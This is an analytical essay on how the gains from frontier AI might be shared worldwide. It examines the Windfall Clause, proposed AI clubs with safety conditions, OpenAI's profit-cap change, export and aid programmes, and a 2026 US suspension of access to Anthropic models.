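| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Next $10.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | Everything over $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe about $371 billion, or 12 per cent of its profit. That is about $45 for each person in the world, which would matter in countries where people live on a few hundred dollars a year. The company would keep more than $2.6 trillion before tax.

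The 1 per cent bracket would give everyone practice while little money was at stake. It would also make the clause easier to enforce in court, because a company that had already paid for several years would struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound.

When the report came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above the first threshold. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of world output. Alphabet, which owns Google, has since passed the threshold. It made about $120 billion before tax in 2024, when world output was about $111 trillion, so it would have owed roughly $90 million.

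OpenAI and Anthropic are much further from the first threshold, which is $120 billion in yearly profit. According to reports from the summer of 2026, even each company's yearly revenue was well below that amount. A company that kept a fifth of its revenue as profit would need yearly sales of $600 billion to reach the first threshold and $6 trillion to reach the 20 per cent bracket.

### Why a company might sign

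A company that signed the clause might find it easier to recruit idealistic researchers and please customers. Governments might be less inclined to seize the company or tax it heavily. These advantages would begin at once, even though the company might never have to pay anything.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company with a 1 per cent chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. The expected cost of all those payments is $649 million when discounted back to 2019 at 10 per cent a year. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million that year.

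The low expected cost also matters legally. Directors of companies registered in Delaware, as many large American companies are, must act in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by what it was likely to cost when the directors made it, as it would judge a grant of stock options.

But the cost is low only if the windfall is distant and unlikely. If the same payments began ten years after signing instead of 41, their expected cost would be about $17 billion. If the chance of a windfall were also 10 per cent, it would be $170 billion, which a board would find much harder to justify. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as the prospect of a windfall became clearer. Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend* that the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf", and no leading AI company has adopted it.

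Another problem is that investors may prefer a rival that keeps all its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could pay its donations in shares that rank behind those of new investors. This would reassure them, but the company could then raise so much money on those terms that little would be left to donate.

### A model of when firms would join

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) are more hopeful in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They add the clause to an earlier model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which works as follows:

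1. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. If the firm wins, its safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster.
2. Safety slows firms down, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
3. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

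Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the second firm. The second firm could overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth no more than losing. If the leader chose a higher safety level, overtaking would be worth more than losing. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

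Now suppose both firms have promised to donate 70 per cent of the prize, and that a donated dollar is worth 70 cents to either of them. Without a disaster, winning is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, and losing is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. The leader can now be completely safe, because the second firm would have to accept a 20 per cent chance of disaster to overtake it, and its expected payoff would then be 0.63, less than the 0.64 it gets by losing. The clause raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.79 and the second firm's from 0.2 to 0.64.

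Bova and colleagues find that firms have more to gain from the clause when the race is more dangerous, for example because there are more competitors or they are more evenly matched. Firms often want to join even after learning who is ahead. Bova and colleagues therefore conclude that firms would have little reason to abandon a clause they had signed earlier.

That conclusion doesn't hold for a firm with a large lead. If the leader in the example were ahead by 0.5 or more, it could be completely safe without the clause, so signing would gain it nothing and reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.79. Bova and colleagues mention this case but give it little weight. But in their standard example of two firms, the leader would be that far ahead about 56 per cent of the time.

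The model also relies on much larger donations than the illustrative brackets would produce. If the firms promised 12 per cent, the share owed on the $3 trillion profit, the leader's safety level would rise only from 0.40 to 0.44. The model assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that the winner then pays. Firms are the only players, so the people who would receive the money have no part in the bargaining.

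### Who would spend the money

O'Keefe and colleagues want the spending to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the companies, and admit that these aims may conflict. On legitimacy, they write that "all people should have some voice in ensuring their needs are heard". People might elect some of the decision-makers, for example, or have a right to challenge the spending in court. But the companies might also get some influence, to encourage them to sign.

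The report sketches three possible bodies:

- **Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund:** Experts from several countries would pay for the projects that did most good per dollar. They could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own country.
- **Windfall Trust:** Everyone alive would be an equal beneficiary and could hold the trustees to account as the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can.
- **AI for Good Fund:** Teams would use AI to pursue goals that governments have already agreed at the United Nations. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives might share seats on the board.

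These would give recipients very different amounts of control. Under the first, a health minister could only apply for a grant and hope the experts agreed. Under the third, the minister's government might have a seat on the board, but the company that was paying might have one too.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how to divide the money between countries. If the 193 members of the United Nations received equal shares of the $371 billion, each would get $1.9 billion. If the fund divided the money in proportion to population, India would get about $65 billion and Togo about $0.4 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility of giving poorer people more, which neither method would do. Governments would probably fight hard over this choice, and the report doesn't settle who would make it.

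### A say over the money but not the AI

Even recipients who controlled the whole fund would have no say over the AI that generated its money. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this. They sympathize with the objection that everyone should have a say in how such a powerful technology is used, but leave control for later work. If a company paid in shares instead of cash, the shares would carry no votes. The company in the earlier example could sign the clause and still release its dangerous system over the small country's objections.

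One of the report's historical precedents has the same problem. Union Minière, a company based in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium mining while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare in the colony. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The Congolese had no say over the mine, the bomb, or the decision to turn down money meant for them.

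O'Keefe and colleagues discuss an alternative that would share some control. A public fund would buy shares in AI companies and let everyone vote on how to use those shares. But large stakes would be very expensive, and some companies, including Alphabet, have share structures that prevent outsiders from gaining control. Many others have defences that take effect when a single buyer acquires as little as 10 or 15 per cent of the shares.

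The Windfall Trust could also try to use its money to gain control, since the report suggests it might buy the company or its assets. But the owners would have to agree to sell, and by then the company would already have made the decisions that brought it the windfall.

### Acting before the wealth arrives

Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that the Windfall Clause would take effect too late. By the time a company owed large sums, it might be powerful enough to avoid paying, and everyone else might be too weak to make it pay. Huang criticised the clause earlier in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*.

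Predistribution gives people the means to earn an income before inequality grows, instead of moving money to them afterwards. Huang and Manning would provide skills, electricity, internet access, computing power and shares in AI companies. They point to the American GI Bill of 1944, which gave returning soldiers education, housing and business loans. They think that people who live on transfers become dependants, and that governments that no longer need their citizens' taxes will have less reason to listen to them. They warn that the result between countries could be "a new global feudalism".

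O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They accept that a company with large obligations would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges. Their suggested protections include choosing courts with wide reach and strong enforcement powers, and giving the fund access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. Someone would still have to enforce these protections against the company, so they don't remove the commitment problem. The best reply is that a company would sign before it had the power to refuse, but this helps only if the company can still be made to keep its promise afterwards.

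Huang and Manning are right that it's safer to give people assets early, especially ones that nobody can take back. Some of their examples are less secure, since a developer that charges poor countries less can raise the price later. They also admire Norway, which taxes oil companies at 78 per cent and saves the money for its citizens, but Norway could do this because the oil was in its waters. A country with no AI company can tax only what foreign companies do within its borders.

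Predistribution also would not necessarily give recipients a say over frontier AI. Huang and Manning call for "genuine power-sharing" as well as shared profits, and argue that wider ownership would lead to more varied decisions about technology. Wider ownership could have that effect if the shares came with votes, but giving people skills and cheap computing power would not give them a vote.

### How OpenAI removed its profit cap

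OpenAI, then a nonprofit, made a similar promise in 2019 when it created a company under its control to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues, whose report OpenAI helped to fund, cited the cap as a precedent for the Windfall Clause.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, and will get more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI argued that a cap had made sense when a single company might dominate AI, but not when several were competing.

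The foundation may do better under this arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, because its shares gain value from the start. The arrangement differs most from the cap if OpenAI makes extreme profits. Suppose an early investor's $10 million had grown to $3 billion. The cap would have limited the investor to $1 billion and sent the other $2 billion to the nonprofit, whereas now the investor keeps the full $3 billion.

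Very few people had the power to object. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court, but they negotiated conditions and let the change proceed. Microsoft, a major investor, had to consent. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued. American charities and former employees could write to the attorneys general. People in other countries had no recognised way to defend their interest in the cap, even though OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity.

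O'Keefe and colleagues noted that usually only state attorneys general can sue the managers of an American charity for misusing its money, and that they have little incentive to do so. The report suggests that a fund's charter give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them. A Windfall Clause would also be a contract with a separate body entitled to the money, whereas OpenAI's cap was an arrangement between a company and its own parent, which had largely the same directors. But a separate body would protect the recipients better only if it was independent enough to refuse the company's requests to change the terms.

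The foundation still appoints the company's directors, so it has much more control than the Windfall Clause would give a fund. No foreign government or international body has a right to choose the foundation's own directors.

### A wealth fund for American citizens

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the proposal as saying that the fund's returns could be "distributed directly to citizens". Brave New Coin describes a nationally managed fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would give every American citizen a stake. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory", so the proposal, unlike the Windfall Clause, isn't a binding promise.

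The proposal doesn't specify how to pay for the fund. According to Noema, Altman has separately suggested a 2.5 per cent tax on companies above a certain value. OpenAI's paper also recommends higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, according to The Decoder.

Such a fund would partly answer the criticism that the Windfall Clause acts too late, because it could pay out of ordinary profits long before any company's profits reached 1 per cent of world output. But it would exclude foreigners. O'Keefe and colleagues had preferred a worldwide clause to national taxes because they expected taxes on AI profits to benefit mainly the citizens of the country that collected them.

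A national fund is more attractive to American politicians because the $371 billion in the earlier example would give everyone in the United States about $1,100, but only $45 if it were shared with everyone in the world. Another government could set up its own fund and buy shares in the same companies for its citizens, but it would have to find the money itself, as it would under Bostrom's proposal.

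## Benefits for states that join: an AI club with safety conditions

People who received money under the Windfall Clause would not have to meet any conditions. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), a later proposal by the Windfall Clause report's lead author, would set substantial conditions for recipients. It describes a club of states, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits. They would also use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from building dangerous systems.

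In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) divides similar work between an International AI Agency and a treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the IAEA and the NPT. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues at Oxford, 2025) combines three aims: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

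None of these clubs exists. Experts, states and international organisations have recommended dozens of institutions for governing AI but have created very few, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*.

### What members would get and give up

O'Keefe would let poorer members choose their benefits. They might want cash, training, cheaper access to frontier models, help adapting those models to local needs, or computing capacity to run them. The countries that gained most from AI would pay. He describes the benefits as compensation for the burdens of regulation. He thinks they would have to be ambitious because many people in the Global South feel that earlier programmes, including the nuclear agency's, fell short.

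In return, each member would ensure that any frontier system built or used on its territory met the club's safety standards. It would also monitor large computing providers and help keep dangerous models away from non-members. The standards would cover only risks of global catastrophe, so members could regulate everything else as they liked.

In Belfield's proposal, the main benefit is access to chips. A state could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if it complied with the agency's safeguards, which would include regulating frontier training and tracking the chips. The agency would also help countries with skills and computing infrastructure. Belfield stresses that the treaty would cover only about one in every 400,000 chips. But companies also use those chips to run finished models on a large scale, so a country with no plans to train a frontier model might still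 need them, for example to run models for its hospitals.

The Oxford framework gives more weight to what recipients want. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who co-wrote it, had warned a few months earlier that benefit sharing designed to suit the United States might concentrate power further. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) was written for the February 2026 AI summit in India. Its practical suggestions include a public stock of datasets and models, with a first hub at India's national supercomputers, and patent pools like those that widened access to medicines. Countries would accept licensing terms and safeguards against misuse.

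### Who writes the rules and who checks

O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. He suggests that they negotiate common standards, which each member would write into its own law. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would review one another. The most powerful members would also use intelligence, police work and diplomacy. A member that didn't comply could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier hardware and software.

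One of O'Keefe's models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its rules, partly because banks are wary of places on its public list of offenders. O'Keefe's standards would not be directly binding on states either, but a country that needed chips would find them hard to refuse.

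Belfield's agency would shape the safeguards and monitor compliance. It might begin by checking that companies had published the documents they promised, then monitor data centres remotely, and eventually send inspectors. He expects the safeguards to grow out of AI summits and cooperation between national AI safety institutes. The network of institutes he describes consists of ten countries and the European Union. It includes no African or Latin American countries, although Kenya had joined by the network's first meeting.

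Existing agreements have a similar bias. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations count of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none. Countries that joined a club based on these initiatives would mostly be accepting rules that others had written.

The Oxford summit paper suggests that researchers from developing countries lead a review of how AI systems help and harm people there after release, including harms from biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work. This would bring in evidence that a club concerned only with catastrophe could miss, but it would not check whether governments were keeping their promises.

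It's also unclear who could discipline the founders. A club could easily expel a small member, but if it expelled the United States, it would lose the leading AI companies and the leading chip designer. The Netherlands and Japan could in principle withhold chipmaking equipment, though doing so would greatly harm them. O'Keefe admits that states may find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than private companies, and may be lenient with their national champions.

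### When joining pays

A state that cares only about its own gains will join if the benefits of membership (B), minus what it loses by complying (C), are worth more than what it could get outside (O), that is, if B − C > O. The outside option includes whatever the state could buy on the open market, build for itself or get from a rival supplier.

Suppose a country can freely buy chips and AI services, which is worth 50 a year to it, and complying with the club's rules would cost it 20. The founders could persuade it to join by offering more, or by refusing to sell chips to non-members, which would reduce the value of staying out to 15.

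| Founders' policy | Value inside | Value outside | Decision | Compared with 50 before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell chips to everyone, offer benefits of 60 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 50 | Stays out | No change |
| Sell chips to everyone, offer benefits of 75 | 75 − 20 = 55 | 50 | Joins | 5 better |
| Withhold chips, offer benefits of 60 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 15 | Joins | 10 worse |
| Withhold chips, offer benefits of 36 | 36 − 20 = 16 | 15 | Joins | 34 worse |

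The country joins in three of the four cases but is better off in only one, so its signature isn't evidence that it gained from the club. Withholding chips could also save the founders money, because they could offer less than half of the 75 and the country would still sign.

The table leaves out the safety that the club produces. Suppose better regulation makes a disaster less likely, and that this is worth 12 to the country whether or not it joins. Adding 12 to both options doesn't change the decision, so the founders can't rely on safety alone to attract members. But it does affect whether the country is better off than before the club existed. In the third case the country would have 52, slightly more than the original 50, even though it joined under pressure. In the fourth it would have only 28. A country could therefore be forced into a club that was good for it, but the founders would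 be tempted to overestimate the value of the added safety.

A rival supplier would reduce the founders' bargaining power. If China sold non-members chips and models worth 35 to the country, the founders would have to offer benefits worth more than 55. This competition might protect a poor country better than a minority vote would, but it would also weaken the safety rules if China sold without conditions. O'Keefe accepts that the club would be much weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside.

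A country's outside option can shrink after it joins, because it may drop other suppliers and build its public services around the club's systems. If O fell from 15 to 5, the founders could add rules costing a member in the third case almost 35 a year before it would be better off leaving. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests carrying out agreements in small, reversible steps. His example is China halting an AI programme without dismantling it, so that China could restart it if the United States broke its word. A smaller country might do something similar by keeping a second cloud provider.

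### When an offer becomes coercion

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized a test that compares a proposal with a baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than the baseline, and an offer if not. "Join or lose your chips" is a threat if the baseline is the 50 that the country had before. The founders would reply that the country never had a right to their chips, so the proper baseline is having none.

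The founders' reply is reasonable if they are refusing to sell because the buyer could do serious damage with the chips. One test is whether they would still refuse if this had no effect on the country's decision to join. They probably would if the chips were for a data centre big enough to train a dangerous model in a state with no safety rules. But they would have little reason to withhold a few hundred chips used to translate for nurses, except to put pressure on the government.

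By this test, Belfield's treaty is easier to defend than expulsion from O'Keefe's club, because it covers only large quantities of advanced chips, while an expelled member of the club would lose frontier software too. Belfield acknowledges that states would have an incentive to take part "whether they initially agreed with it or not", and he expects complaints about an unfair hierarchy like those about the nuclear treaty. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole market, and that his treaty would at least give restricted countries a way to regain access. This is a good answer for China, but it doesn't address the complaint of a country that can now buy chips freely.

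Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then ease the restrictions in return for a deal that mainly preserves their own lead. They add that a fair arrangement can become coercive once recipients depend on it, and that even safety measures adopted in good faith may limit how freely recipients can use what they are given.

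The United States came close to doing the first of these in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule. The rule split the world into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Many other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, would have faced new limits. The White House offered to double a country's limit if its government signed an agreement to align its technology security with American policy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, days before it was due to take effect.

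Washington did worry that companies would resell chips to China through third countries. It's harder to believe that Swiss laboratories posed a danger that ended when Switzerland signed an agreement, so the limits probably also served as leverage.

Benefits can also discourage a country from wanting its own capability. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised the American government to enforce export controls more strictly while widening access to AI applications, partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". A country might sensibly accept that access, since frontier computing is extremely expensive, but the offer would be designed to weaken any desire it had for technological self-determination.

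### Trying to change a rule from inside

Suppose a member's health ministry has adapted a large open-weight model to answer patients' questions in local languages. The club requires expensive safety tests for any system based on a model above a certain size. The ministry thinks its system is harmless and wants an exemption.

In O'Keefe's club, the government could ask for one the next time members negotiated standards. He wants recipients "in the driver's seat" in describing the benefits they would find attractive, and well represented in shaping the whole package from the beginning. He also suggests procedures to restrain powerful members that act alone on export controls, but he doesn't propose a voting rule or an appeals body. Since each member would write its own law, the government could quietly interpret the standard in its own favour. If inspectors or other members objected, the government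 would have to give way or risk expulsion.

Belfield's account of the agency and the treaty doesn't include a vote or an appeal either. A state that failed to comply would lose its chip imports until the participating states were satisfied that it had changed. If his agency had a Board like the nuclear agency's, a government might have to wait years for a seat, and would then have one of 35 votes.

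A state that left the club would soon be at a disadvantage, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. Belfield also discusses chips that would slow down or stop working unless their approval was regularly renewed. He intends this for smuggled chips, but it could also disable chips that a departing member had bought legally.

Under the Oxford proposals, the ministry could report its experience to the post-release review and join forces with other countries that have the same need. But agreeing on the aims of redistribution, technology transfer and non-proliferation doesn't settle who decides when those aims conflict, as they do here.

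Justen suggests that the United States might let other countries add tests to those it runs on frontier models. Our ministry could add one in its own languages, which might reveal dangers that English-speaking testers had missed, but it couldn't remove a test it thought pointless.

A treaty could also let a member refuse one rule without leaving. Norway, which isn't in the European Union, follows many EU rules in return for access to the EU's market. It can comment on drafts but has no vote. It can refuse a new rule, but the EU can then suspend the related part of the agreement and leave the rest in force. An AI club could do the same, so that a country in a dispute about health software would keep its access to chips.

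The ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper addressed to the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses. A continuity clause might let an expelled member's hospitals keep their AI systems for two years, while sales of new chips for training stopped at once. This would avoid putting patients at risk and address most of O'Keefe's worry that a state might collect computing power and model weights and then leave the club.

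### Three defences of the club

If the safety conditions work, they would protect everyone, including countries outside the club. But most of the protection would come from the founders regulating their own companies, since hardly any other country has a frontier developer. The best reason for extending the rules to small states is Belfield's point that a developer could move to a "compute haven" to escape regulation, as companies move to tax havens. That justifies controls on large data centres, but not on every use of a frontier model.

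They can also say that joining is voluntary. Norway's choice was voluntary because it could have had full membership with a vote, which its citizens rejected in a 1994 referendum. The country in the table had no such alternative once the founders withheld chips. Its government could still refuse, and joining might even be wise, but its consent would be little evidence that the rules were fair.

Finally, a club can let states join first and give them a say in its decisions later. The Financial Action Task Force put Russia and Nauru on its first list of uncooperative places in 2000. Russia changed its laws, became a full member in 2003, and had a say in writing the rules until the other members suspended it in 2023. Nauru came off the list in 2005 but has never become a full member. Russia had a large economy and the other members needed its cooperation, which was not true of Nauru. The founders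 of an AI club would probably also favor the states they needed if they could choose which members got a vote. The treaty could instead give every member a vote automatically after, say, five years of passing inspections, but small states would have to insist on this before they joined.

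## AI programmes for developing countries, 2023–2026

No AI club of this kind exists yet, but governments and companies already run programmes that bring AI to developing countries. They offer training, free credits, data centres or finished models, mostly on terms they set themselves. In 2023 the United States promised $15 million in foreign aid to help other countries develop and govern AI. By 2026 it was helping groups of American companies sell AI abroad.

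### From aid to exports

In September 2024 the State Department and eight companies launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Together they promised more than $100 million to widen access to computing power and models, train people and build local datasets. *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (U.S. Department of State, 2024) lists pledges of very different sizes. OpenAI offered an initial $1 million in credits for using its models, and Anthropic up to $1 million. Amazon offered $10 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia $10 million a year in training. Google mentioned a $120 million global fund for AI education. The State Department planned to add $33 million, of which only $10 million was for closing the gap in access.

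Divided among the roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries, OpenAI's $1 million would be less than $8,000 each. Microsoft listed more than $12 billion of investment in data centres, internet connections and training, over a hundred times the partnership's headline figure. But most of that is a business investment, because Microsoft can charge for the use of its data centres. The U.S. Department of State acknowledged this mixture of motives, saying that making AI more inclusive was "not an act of generosity" but in the interest of the United States and its firms.

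The partnership invited applications until 31 January 2025. On 20 January, President Trump took office and suspended new foreign aid pending a review. In July 2025, he ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.

According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), the packages must exclude Chinese technology from all key layers, and the company responsible for the model must be at least 51 per cent American-owned. Each group must also name a target country or region, identify its foreign competitors there and explain how the sale would advance American interests. The selection criteria listed in Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* cover the programme's rules,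 American policy goals, national security and cybersecurity, but not the buyer's development.

The programme started slowly, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes delays and confusion. By the summer of 2026 companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, since the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". The chosen groups get diplomatic help, faster reviews of export licences and referrals for federal financing (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). They still have to find customers, because selection doesn't come with an export contract (Free Press Journal,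 *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 2026).

China has concentrated on training. In its capacity-building plan of September 2024, it promised ten courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports that China offered these countries 5,000 specialised training places, or about 40 each, in July 2026, at the Shanghai conference where it also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. Nobody can take the training back, but engineers trained on Chinese systems may keep choosing them, or may emigrate.

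The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion AI initiative for Africa in November 2025. An Emirati export-finance office is to help run it, so some of the money may pay for Emirati products. Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, began with $400 million in pledges from governments, charities and companies to fund open datasets and tools.

India held the next summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South. Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* reports that participants demanded more of a voice. Governments there endorsed a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply anything. Guterres asked at the summit for a $3 billion United Nations fund for AI skills, data and computing power.

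OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, offers governments help with data centres, versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs, and funds for start-ups. OpenAI expects its partners to contribute money too, including to Stargate, its own data-centre project.

The table compares seven of these programmes. It gives the money promised, because it is unclear how much any of them has spent.

| Programme | What it provides | Money promised | Who owns hardware and data | Who can end it | Recipients' say |
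|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | Credits, training, datasets | Over $100 million | Companies own the cloud and models | State Department and each company | Could apply for support |
| American AI Exports Program | Complete AI packages for sale | No grants; possible federal financing | Depends on the sale | Seller, or US government through export controls | As customers |
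| China's training places | 5,000 places | Unclear | Trainees keep their skills | Chinese government | Unclear |
| UAE initiative for Africa | AI infrastructure and services | $1 billion | Depends on the project | UAE government | Can negotiate projects |
| Current AI | Open datasets and tools | $400 million at launch | Much of it meant to be open | Its funders | Some developing countries backed its launch |
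| Proposed UN fund | Skills, data, computing power | $3 billion target | Undecided | Donors, by not paying | Undecided |
| OpenAI for Countries | Data centres, adapted ChatGPT, start-up funds | Depends on the deal | OpenAI owns its models; data centres vary | OpenAI or US government | Can negotiate the deal |

None of them gives a recipient a vote on which models the supplier trains or releases.

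### Aid and market entry

One way to separate aid from market entry is by who pays. The partnership's credits were aid because the companies gave them away, but they also resembled a free trial, since a project may have built its software around one supplier by the time its credits run out. Under the exports programme, the foreign buyer pays, perhaps with an American loan.

The largest supplies of advanced chips go to countries that can afford them. In November 2026 the United States agreed to let tens of billions of dollars' worth go to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar is one of the world's richest countries per person.

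Market entry isn't necessarily worse for the recipients, because a paying customer has a contract and a profitable supplier has a reason to continue. The partnership, by contrast, lost its political sponsors four months after its launch, when the administration changed.

It's harder to tell whether a programme adds anything to what the market would have supplied. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the exports programme merely to approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times without any benefit-sharing scheme.

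### Use and results

Microsoft reported that by late 2025, 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North were using AI tools, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South, and that use had grown nearly twice as fast in the North. The programmes had not closed the gap by then, but the exports programme can't fairly be blamed, because it chose its first groups a year later. Microsoft sells AI, and its figures don't show whether users gained anything from it.

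For *Closing the Adoption Gap* (New America, July 2026), Kapur and Rosenberg used interviews, surveys and case studies to examine how people in the Global South use AI. They argue that the public debate pays too much attention to frontier capabilities. In their view, the larger problem is the gap between what AI can do and what it does in places with little money, limited state capacity and fragile institutions, where people have to fit it into existing work and social structures.

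If this is right, another data centre will do little for a clinic whose nurses have no time to learn new software. It would also be a reason to give recipients a say over the programmes, since the nurses know better than a supplier in California how their clinic works.

Trials of particular uses have had mixed results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an assistant, based on an OpenAI model, that warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it, but the study found no clear difference in the share of patients who said they felt better. OpenAI helped to carry out the study, so independent replication would be valuable.

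*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) describes another Kenyan experiment, in which small-business owners could ask an AI adviser for help. On average, it made no difference. Owners who had been doing well improved, while those who had been struggling did worse. The adviser used GPT-4, so a newer model might do better, but owners would still have to judge which advice to follow.

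Forecasts of the total gain are much less reliable than trials. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* says AI could generate $1.2 trillion for Africa's economy by 2030, or about 6 per cent of its GDP. These figures are inconsistent, because 6 per cent of Africa's GDP of roughly $3 trillion is less than $200 billion. The $1.2 trillion might be a total over several years.

### When a supplier switches off a model

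*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, asks whether the Global South will own AI or "merely rent it". The difference matters most when access ends. For example, a health ministry might give its nurses an AI assistant to check symptoms and doses. If the assistant runs on a foreign company's model over the internet, the ministry needs no chips and can start within days, but the company can end the service from abroad.

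On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

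The government was apparently worried about a way to get around Fable's safeguards, which limit its use for cyberattacks. That is a legitimate reason to act quickly, but Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. The Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* points out that institutions abroad had no warning or chance to appeal. The government lifted the suspension on 1 July, after 19 days.

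The direct damage was small because Fable had been public for only a few days. Siglia, a South African start-up, had just moved its software agents to Fable. TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI* reports that Siglia's technical co-founder found on Sunday that all 275 agents had stopped. Anthropic's older models still worked, so an automatic fallback to them would probably have kept many of the agents running.

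Our health ministry could prepare in the same way. Switching to an older model might take an hour, though someone would have to check that it still gave safe advice in the nurses' languages. If the order covered every American model, the ministry would need a supplier from another country or a model of its own.

India had more at stake. It is the second-largest market for Anthropic's Claude models, with 5.8 per cent of use of Claude's website and app, according to Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative*. Some Indian companies and government agencies had received early access to Mythos that month to look for weaknesses in their software. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* quoted one Indian security executive as saying that the withdrawal created an "immediate and dangerous asymmetry of defence".

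Wiaterek and Snoeij had suggested that India use the size of its market to bargain with AI companies. That might work on a company that wants to keep its customers, but the American government stopped Anthropic from serving customers it wanted to keep.

### Foreign chips in a national data centre

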